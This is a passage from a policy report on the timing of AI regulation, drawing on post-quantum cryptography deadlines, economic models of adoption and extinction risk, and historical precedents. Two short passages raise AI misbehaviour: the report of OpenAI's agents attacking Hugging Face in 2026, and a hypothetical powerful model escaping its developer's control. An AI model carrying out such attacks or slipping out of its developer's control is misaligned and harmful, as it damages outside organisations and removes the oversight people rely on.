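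| United States (federal) | Agencies plan in 2026 | Keys by end of 2030, signatures by end of 2031 | 2035 |
| United Kingdom | Organisations find what needs replacing by 2028 | 2031 | 2035 |
| European Union | Countries begin by end of 2026 | 2030 | Medium-risk uses by 2035 |

techUK's *UK post-quantum cryptography* notes that the British dates are advice, whereas the American dates for important federal systems are binding. They come from the White House's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), an executive order issued in June. The order also starts the process of requiring federal contractors to comply by the end of 2030. It leaves out national security systems, which have separate rules. From 1 January 2027, new purchases for those systems must be quantum-resistant.

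Until this year, the federal government had only a general goal of moving as much as feasible to quantum-resistant encryption by 2035. Officials could set earlier dates once the standards existed. Ann Dunkin, a former chief information officer at the US Department of Energy, still called 2031 "too late" in FedScoop's *Agencies have four months to finalize quantum-ready migration plans*. Mosca's inequality shows why someone might agree. If an agency switches its keys at the end of 2030 and a quantum computer that can break the old ones arrives at the end of 2035, any message sent from 2026 through 2030 that had to stay secret for ten years will be exposed too early.

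### The falling estimate of what an attack needs

Quantum computers store information in qubits, which are error-prone, so engineers plan to combine many physical qubits into one reliable "logical" qubit. The table shows researchers' estimates of how many physical qubits it would take to break RSA-2048.

| Published | Physical qubits | Running time | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 20 million | 8 hours | Superconducting |
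| May 2025 | Under 1 million | Under a week | Superconducting |
| Early 2026 | Under 100,000 | Nearly a month | Superconducting, with many more connections between qubits |
| October 2026 | 22,593 | 3.14 days | "Cat" qubits, designed to resist one kind of error |

The fall from 20 million qubits to under one million is the most informative, because both estimates assume similar hardware. The later estimates depend on harder engineering. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026) warns that the early-2026 Pinnacle design has not been thoroughly simulated and lacks an efficient way to correct its errors. Cat qubits are designed to suppress errors called bit flips, and the estimate for them roughly doubles, to 45,000, if they can do so for only about an hour, according to *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (2026).

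No existing machine comes close to any of these figures. *Quantum Horizon* (2026) puts the largest at about 1,000 to 1,200 physical qubits, with at most about a hundred logical ones. But most of the fall in the estimates came from better algorithms and designs, not from larger computers.

A trigger based on hardware can come too late. Suppose a government had decided in 2019 to start replacing its encryption once somebody built a machine with two million qubits, a tenth of the number then thought necessary to break it. By 2025, fewer than one million seemed to be enough, so the encryption could have been broken before the trigger was met. A fixed threshold for AI training compute can fail in the same way, because better methods reduce the compute that a dangerous system needs.

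### The warnings of December 2026

AI has also made the timetable less certain. On 30 November, Anthropic announced that an unreleased Claude model had found a new quantum method for attacking some of the mathematics behind two of the new standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Both rely on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Anthropic said the method did not break either standard in practice, but the company was now somewhat less confident in their mathematics over the long run, according to Free Press Journal's *AI Fear*.

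Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said an attack would need resources "far beyond the capabilities of any realistic future computer" (Woollacott, *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*, 2026). Christopher Peikert, one of the cryptographers who reviewed the work, said Anthropic had found no improved attack on the standards themselves.

Two days after the announcement, the NSA urged the owners of national security systems to upgrade faster. Several unnamed AI companies had privately told the government about discoveries that affect encryption already in use. The NSA and two other agencies said these discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat". The public cannot judge that claim because the agencies have not published the details. Still, Z in Mosca's inequality may now depend on AI research as well as quantum engineering.

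None of the governments moved its deadlines. The NCSC told organisations to keep to its timetable and complete their highest-priority work by 1 January 2031. The cryptographer Daniele Micciancio pointed out that organisations that stopped migrating would remain on RSA, which is much easier for a quantum computer to break. His colleague Vinod Vaikuntanathan recommended hybrid systems that combine several methods, so that an attacker would have to break all of them.

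### What AI regulators can copy

The most useful lesson is to plan from the lead time. Craig Gidney of Google, who produced the 2025 estimate, supports phasing out vulnerable systems between 2030 and 2035, even though he does not expect a large enough quantum computer by 2030. He writes in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers* (2025), "I prefer security to not be contingent on progress being slow." Sarma and colleagues recommend the same approach for AI, and note that defence planners prepare for a conflict over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is.

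Mosca's inequality also works for AI if X is the number of years a decision made today stays in effect. Suppose hospitals sign seven-year contracts for AI systems, a safety rule for new contracts takes two years to write, and the systems will be capable enough to need the rule in eight years. A contract signed just before the rule begins will run until year nine, so the rule won't cover that system for the first year it is needed. X has no limit when a developer publishes a model for anyone to download, because nobody can recall the copies. People may also make those copies more capable later with better run-time methods.

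The comparison fails on the remedy. Governments can order agencies to adopt post-quantum cryptography by 2030 because cryptographers have agreed on what to install. Many existing computers and phones need only a software update, according to the NCSC's *Migrating to post-quantum cryptography*, although replacing encryption across a whole organisation is very complicated. No comparable standard exists for making very capable AI safe, so a deadline for AI can only require measures that people already know how to carry out, such as employing inspectors, securing data centres or building a working way to shut a system down.

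Even the cryptographic remedy may need replacing, which is why the NCSC's *Cryptographic agility* (2026) advises organisations to keep pace with a field that is developing faster than they are used to. That means building systems whose algorithms they can change without rebuilding everything else. Legislators could treat the compute threshold in the same way. The law would state which dangers make a model subject to the rules, and an agency could replace the method of identifying those models when developers start building them differently.

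## Whether it costs more to act too early or too late

Passing a rule early is less risky if an agency can correct it later. Many AI rules will be harder to change, so legislators have to compare the damage AI might do before a rule is ready with the damage a bad rule might do. People who agree on every forecast can still disagree about which damage would be worse.

### The case for acting early

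The International AI Safety Report, which about 100 experts published in 2025 with the backing of 30 countries, describes an "evidence dilemma". If governments act on thin evidence, their measures may be useless or unnecessary, but if they wait for strong evidence, the harm may come before they have any protection. Collingridge described a similar dilemma, but AI can improve in sudden jumps, which leave less time between the first good evidence and the harm.

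Some harms are also permanent. Nobody can recall a dangerous model once people have downloaded it, or bring back people killed by an engineered disease. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) gives a milder example, in which schools might be unable to give up chatbots even after it became clear that the chatbots harmed students' learning.

In a spring 2026 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event, such as an accident or attack, with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. If such an event happens, the experts thought there was an even chance it would come by 2035. Together, these answers imply a roughly 31% chance of such an event by 2035.

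Sarma and colleagues describe a common argument that preparing too late is worse than preparing too early. If transformative AI arrives in the early 2030s, an unprepared government could have no safeguards against dangerous systems. If it arrives in 2050, a government that prepared in the 2020s will have paid early for technical staff, testing and monitoring, which are useful anyway.

The argument for acting early compares the worst result of waiting with the cheapest kind of early action. Hiring people to test AI systems costs some public money, but a licensing system could keep useful products off the market for decades. The argument therefore supports preparing to regulate much more strongly than it supports restricting AI now.

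### The case for waiting

Early rules can protect large companies from competition. A rule that costs every developer $2 million a year takes 20% of a company's revenue if it earns $10 million, but 0.02% if it earns $10 billion. Rules can also discourage developers from publishing open models, which leaves more power with a few laboratories.

Restricting an AI model can block defensive uses as well as harmful ones. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, mention reports that Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of previously unknown software flaws, many of them critical. Attackers and defenders could both use this ability, so a rule that kept the model from everyone might leave the flaws unrepaired. Winter and Bullock also doubt that restricting AI in democracies would make a catastrophe less likely, because authoritarian states would almost certainly continue their research.

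Some losses from early rules are hard to see because, as Sarma and colleagues point out, nobody can count innovations that people never pursued. But researchers can sometimes estimate part of the loss. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) cites a study by Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo, who found that patents on medical implants fell by 35% when companies faced a possible extension of their legal liability. That figure does not measure how many of the missing inventions would have helped patients.

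### The value of keeping a choice open

In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed why an irreversible choice should pass a stricter test than a reversible one. Suppose a government can build a dam now, permanently flooding a valley, or wait ten years to decide. The dam is equally likely to be worth 10 more than the valley or 8 less, and in ten years the government will know which.

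Building the dam now has an expected value of 1, so an ordinary cost–benefit test favours it. But a government that waits can find out whether the dam is worthwhile before deciding to build it, which raises the expected value to 5. The extra 4 is the option value of waiting, so waiting is better unless ten years of the dam's electricity is worth more than that.

Publishing a powerful open model, like building a dam, is hard to reverse, which is a reason to delay publication until people know more. But laws can also be hard to reverse. Winter and Bullock argue that once a government has committed to one regulatory approach, changing course can be difficult and costly. A competitor that closed because of a mistaken rule may never reopen, even after the legislature repeals the rule.

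Option value is therefore a reason to choose whichever action is easier to undo. A three-month hold on publishing a model preserves more choices than either publishing it or setting up a permanent licensing system. The benefit of waiting also depends on learning something during the delay. If the government in the example would know no more about the valley in ten years, it would gain nothing.

### How likely a warning has to be

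A regulator that waits is relying on a warning that comes early enough to respond. In an invented example, the probability that very capable AI arrives within the decade is 0.2. Early rules cost 1 whether or not it arrives. If the government waits and the AI arrives, the cost is 2 if a timely warning allows a late response and 20 if the government is unprepared.

Let w be the chance that a warning comes in time. The expected cost of waiting is:

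0.2 × [2w + 20(1 − w)]

If w is 80%, waiting costs 1.12, so early rules are slightly cheaper. If w is 95%, waiting costs only 0.58. The two choices cost the same when w is about 83%.

The table also shows how likely very capable AI would have to be for early rules to cost less.

| Chance of a timely warning | Expected cost of waiting | Early rules cost less if the chance of arrival is above |
|---|---|---|
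| 50% | 2.20 | 9% |
| 80% | 1.12 | 18% |
| 95% | 0.58 | 34% |
| 100% | 0.40 | 50% |

Someone who puts the chance of arrival at 10% and someone who puts it at 30% should both wait if warnings are 95% reliable, and both support early rules if warnings are only 50% reliable. Their forecasts matter most when reliability is between those levels.

A warning is timely only if the government notices the danger and is able to act on it. With a 95% chance of noticing and then an 85% chance of acting in time, the chance of a timely warning, w, is only about 81%, and early rules cost less than waiting. The delays in 2026, when Australia learned of a breach 83 days after it happened, are a reason to doubt that w is close to 95% today.

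The example assumes that early rules work, which tilts the comparison towards them. If they have a 10% chance of regulating the wrong thing and giving no protection, their expected cost rises to 1.4, and waiting has the lower expected cost whenever w is above 72%. Early rules would still be the minimax regret choice in the original example, however reliable the warning, because their largest regret is 1, compared with 19 for waiting.

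### When waiting reveals the danger

Acemoglu and Lensman ask how quickly an economy should adopt a technology that raises growth but might cause a disaster. In their model, each sector chooses between old technology and AI. They assume a 20% chance that a disaster will eventually happen. If it does, it happens after 20 years on average, and half of the sectors using AI then cannot switch back. The damage in each sector is between one and five times the output that AI produces there.

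Every year without a disaster makes AI look safer. With these numbers, the estimated chance that a disaster is still to come falls from 20% to about 13% after ten years, 8% after 20 and 3% after 40. Sectors with little potential for harm should therefore adopt AI before the more dangerous ones.

Acemoglu and Lensman calculate that full adoption should take about 40 years if AI raises economic growth from 2% to 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it raises growth to 3.8%. Adoption is slower in the second case partly because they assume that more capable AI also does more damage when people misuse it. Faster growth also makes the distant future more valuable, so a short delay matters less compared with protecting that future.

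The model produces long delays partly because of the assumption that AI starts out no more productive than the old technology. Under that assumption, at the lower growth rate, no sector adopts AI for about 18 years. If AI were already 20% more productive, the first sectors would adopt it after about three years, and the last after about 35. The model still supports some delay with this change, but the exact dates mean little because they depend so much on AI's assumed starting productivity.

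Other changes can reverse the result. If the damage in a sector is smaller than AI's output there, faster growth is a reason to adopt AI sooner. Faster adoption can also be best if regulators can prevent misuse, or if using AI reveals its dangers.

In the model, companies adopt AI too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. The government could tax each sector for the expected harm that its companies ignore. If a disaster would cost society three times a sector's AI output but cost the companies only as much as that output, the tax would start at about 71% of output when growth is 2.6%. No company would use AI at that tax rate. A simpler policy would keep AI out of the most dangerous sectors until it looked safer. Acemoglu and Lensman see this as some support for the EU's practice of setting stricter rules for high-risk uses.

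### When only use reveals the danger

Gans challenges the assumption that people learn about AI's harms simply by waiting. Some harms may become visible only after many people use the technology. For example, researchers could test a new social media algorithm in a laboratory, find it harmless, and miss how it changes behaviour across a whole society.

A simplified version of his model has two equal periods. In each period, AI gives a benefit of 1 but might also do damage of 3, for a net result of −2. If nobody could learn anything, a government should allow AI only if the chance of damage is below one-third.

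Suppose AI has a 35% chance of causing damage, and using it everywhere in the first period would reveal whether it does. If the government can then switch AI off, adopting it everywhere has a 65% chance of gaining 2 over the two periods and a 35% chance of losing 2, for an expected gain of 0.6. Adoption is worthwhile as long as the chance of damage is below 50%, because the government learns from a bad first period that it should switch AI off.

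If nobody can switch AI off, adopting it everywhere has an expected value of −0.1. But the government might still gain from a limited trial. Suppose the chance of detecting the damage equals the share of the economy that uses AI. The best choice is then to use AI in about 46% of the economy and expand if no damage appears. This strategy has an expected value of about 0.1.

There is a good argument for allowing reversible uses of AI and watching them closely. *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, published by Project Syndicate, likewise favours small-scale experiments over a pause, so that people can find harms while they can still limit them. But nobody should release a model that might help create a pandemic to learn whether it does. Laboratory tests are the only acceptable way to learn about that kind of danger, even if they miss something.

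Regulators could also let people sue after harm occurs. Gans, in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, finds that this liability works better than advance restrictions in many scenarios. Liability is a weak deterrent if the damage would far exceed what the developer could pay, or if nobody can work out who caused it.

### Economic growth against the risk of extinction

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, considers a harder choice, in which using AI makes people much richer but could kill everyone. In his main example, AI raises consumption by 10% a year and carries a 1% annual risk of human extinction. Jones made up the risk figures to illustrate the trade-off.

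His rule is to continue as long as:

risk × value of a year of life ≤ growth

Here, a year of life in the United States is valued at about $250,000, or roughly six times average annual consumption of $40,000. At today's income, people should therefore accept a risk of up to 10%/6, or about 1.7% a year. As they get richer, each extra dollar matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so at some point they should stop using AI.

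When that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a number called risk aversion.

| Risk aversion | How long to use AI at 1% yearly risk | Rise in consumption | Total chance of extinction | At 2% yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 years | 55-fold | 33% | Stop at once |
| 2 | 4.5 years | 57% | 4% | Stop at once |
| 3 | 2.4 years | 27% | 2% | Stop at once |

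When risk aversion is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being. When it is 2 or more, well-being has an upper limit, so even infinite wealth would not justify a large risk. For example, if it is 2, the value of a year of life is 7c − 1, where c is consumption relative to today's American average. People should stop when this value reaches 10, which happens when c is 1.57.

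Poorer people might reasonably accept more risk. By the same formula, someone with half the average consumption values a year of life at only 2.5 times their annual consumption, and would accept a risk of up to 10%/2.5, or 4% a year.

The most important exception is health. Jones finds that even cautious people might accept a large risk if AI also helped people live much longer, because they would be trading one risk of death for another. His simple model leaves out learning, so it can show whether a risk is worth taking but not whether a government should wait for better evidence first.

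### What happened when rules came early or late

Medicines provide evidence for both sides, and thalidomide supports acting early. From 1957 to 1961, a West German company sold this sedative, which caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 children worldwide. American law already required a safety review before a drug went on sale. The reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept asking for more data, and doctors abroad discovered the birth defects while the drug was still under review, so the United States had far fewer cases than West Germany.

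Congress responded in 1962 by requiring companies to prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that this law had cut the number of new drugs by more than half, although other researchers attributed part of the fall to other causes. The earlier safety review had prevented a disaster, but the 1962 law may have kept some useful treatments from patients.

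When Frances Kelsey held up US approval of thalidomide, the delay worked partly because other countries were using the drug and discovering its effects. A government that delays AI in schools or offices could likewise learn from countries that adopt it first. Delay would protect it much less against AI-assisted cyberattacks, which can cross borders before anyone has learned from them.

Winter and Bullock cite the US Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 as an early rule that aimed at the wrong technology. It regulated digital recorders to limit the copying of music, but people soon began copying music on personal computers, which made the law mostly obsolete. Winter and Bullock think the government's hands-off approach to the early internet has held up better.

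Too much regulation of nuclear power may have prevented cheap, clean electricity and led to hundreds of thousands of early deaths from air pollution. The estimate of deaths depends on how many reactors companies would otherwise have built, which nobody can know.

California nearly made a similar mistake with AI in 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047, which applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. The governor vetoed it. Within months, DeepSeek released R1, and the final training run for its base model apparently cost less than $6 million. The law would not have covered R1, although that matters only if R1 was dangerous enough to need the rules.

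The incidents of 2026 are evidence that regulators can also act too late. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, California's reporting law did not cover the attack, and the EU could not yet enforce its rules on general-purpose models. The damage was limited, so acting late had relatively minor consequences this time.

These cases show that both mistakes happen, but not which is more common. People tend to remember the examples that support their side, and the disasters a rule prevented are hard to count.

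### What the US, EU and UK have chosen

The US federal government has mostly waited, relying on existing powers when a danger seemed urgent. In June 2026, it used export controls to suspend foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. This approach depends on good warnings, but the government abandoned a proposed Biden-era rule that would have required developers to report their safety tests and security measures. It did so after President Trump revoked the executive order behind the proposal. Winter and Bullock estimate that the rule would have required about five companies to each send one email every few months. No federal law clearly requires companies to report incidents, although California and New York have passed their own reporting laws.

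The EU regulated the most powerful models early and delayed its rules for most high-risk uses. Unfinished standards caused most of the delay, but the timing also makes sense. If an employer's AI rejects good applicants, a regulator can find the problem and order a correction, but correcting a rule may not help after a powerful model has escaped its developer's control. The EU also faces pressure to regulate less, including from Mario Draghi's review of European competitiveness, which urged it to concentrate on closing the innovation gap with the United States and China.

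Britain has invested more in detecting danger than in legal powers to stop it. Its AI Security Institute tests leading models, but only with the companies' consent. Britain might therefore have a good chance of seeing a problem but a much lower chance of making a developer fix it in time.

All three could still change course. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the median expert gave a 25% chance that at least one would restrict an AI system's first public release on safety grounds by 2028, and a 75% chance by 2034.

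### Measures that both sides can accept

Winter and Bullock recommend avoiding heavy regulation for now while governments build the ability to regulate well later. They argue that people who want stricter rules should support this too, because a better-informed government would write better strict rules. Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect slow change, already favour several of the same measures.

| Measure | What it gives a regulator | Main cost or dispute |
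|---|---|---|
| Confidential reports from developers | Early evidence of dangerous capabilities | The government must protect trade secrets |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Information that a company might hide | Some employees may bring weak lawsuits |
| Government and independent testing | Evidence that does not depend on the developer | Testers need access and scarce expertise |
| Outside audits | A check on whether companies follow their safety plans | More work for companies than reporting |
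| Definitions that an agency can update | Rules that keep up with new methods | Officials gain power that legislators would otherwise hold |

Existing whistleblower laws leave gaps that governments could close cheaply. California's SB 53 protects only certain employees who work on catastrophic risks. Since August 2026, the EU has protected people who report breaches of its AI Act, but generally not those who report a danger that breaks no law. A bill in the US Congress, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would protect people who report serious dangers to public safety even when the company had acted legally.

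Governments also need to decide how much money, effort and political capital to put into these measures. Winter and Bullock would accept an "almost unlimited" amount, because even a small chance of making the arrival of transformative AI go better could be worth it. Sarma and colleagues warn that this kind of reasoning can justify nearly any precaution.

In the invented example, raising the chance of a timely warning from 80% to 95% reduces the expected cost of waiting from 1.12 to 0.58, so it is worth spending up to 0.54 on the reporting, testing and emergency powers that would achieve this. If they cost 0.3, the total is 0.88, which is less than early rules or waiting unprepared would cost. If they cost 0.5, the total is 1.08, and early rules are cheaper.

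People who want to wait may fear that a new agency will look for reasons to regulate, while those who want to act early may fear that legislators will pass a reporting law and consider the problem solved. A legislature could address both concerns by stating what evidence would allow the agency to impose stricter rules and making those rules expire unless the legislature renews them.
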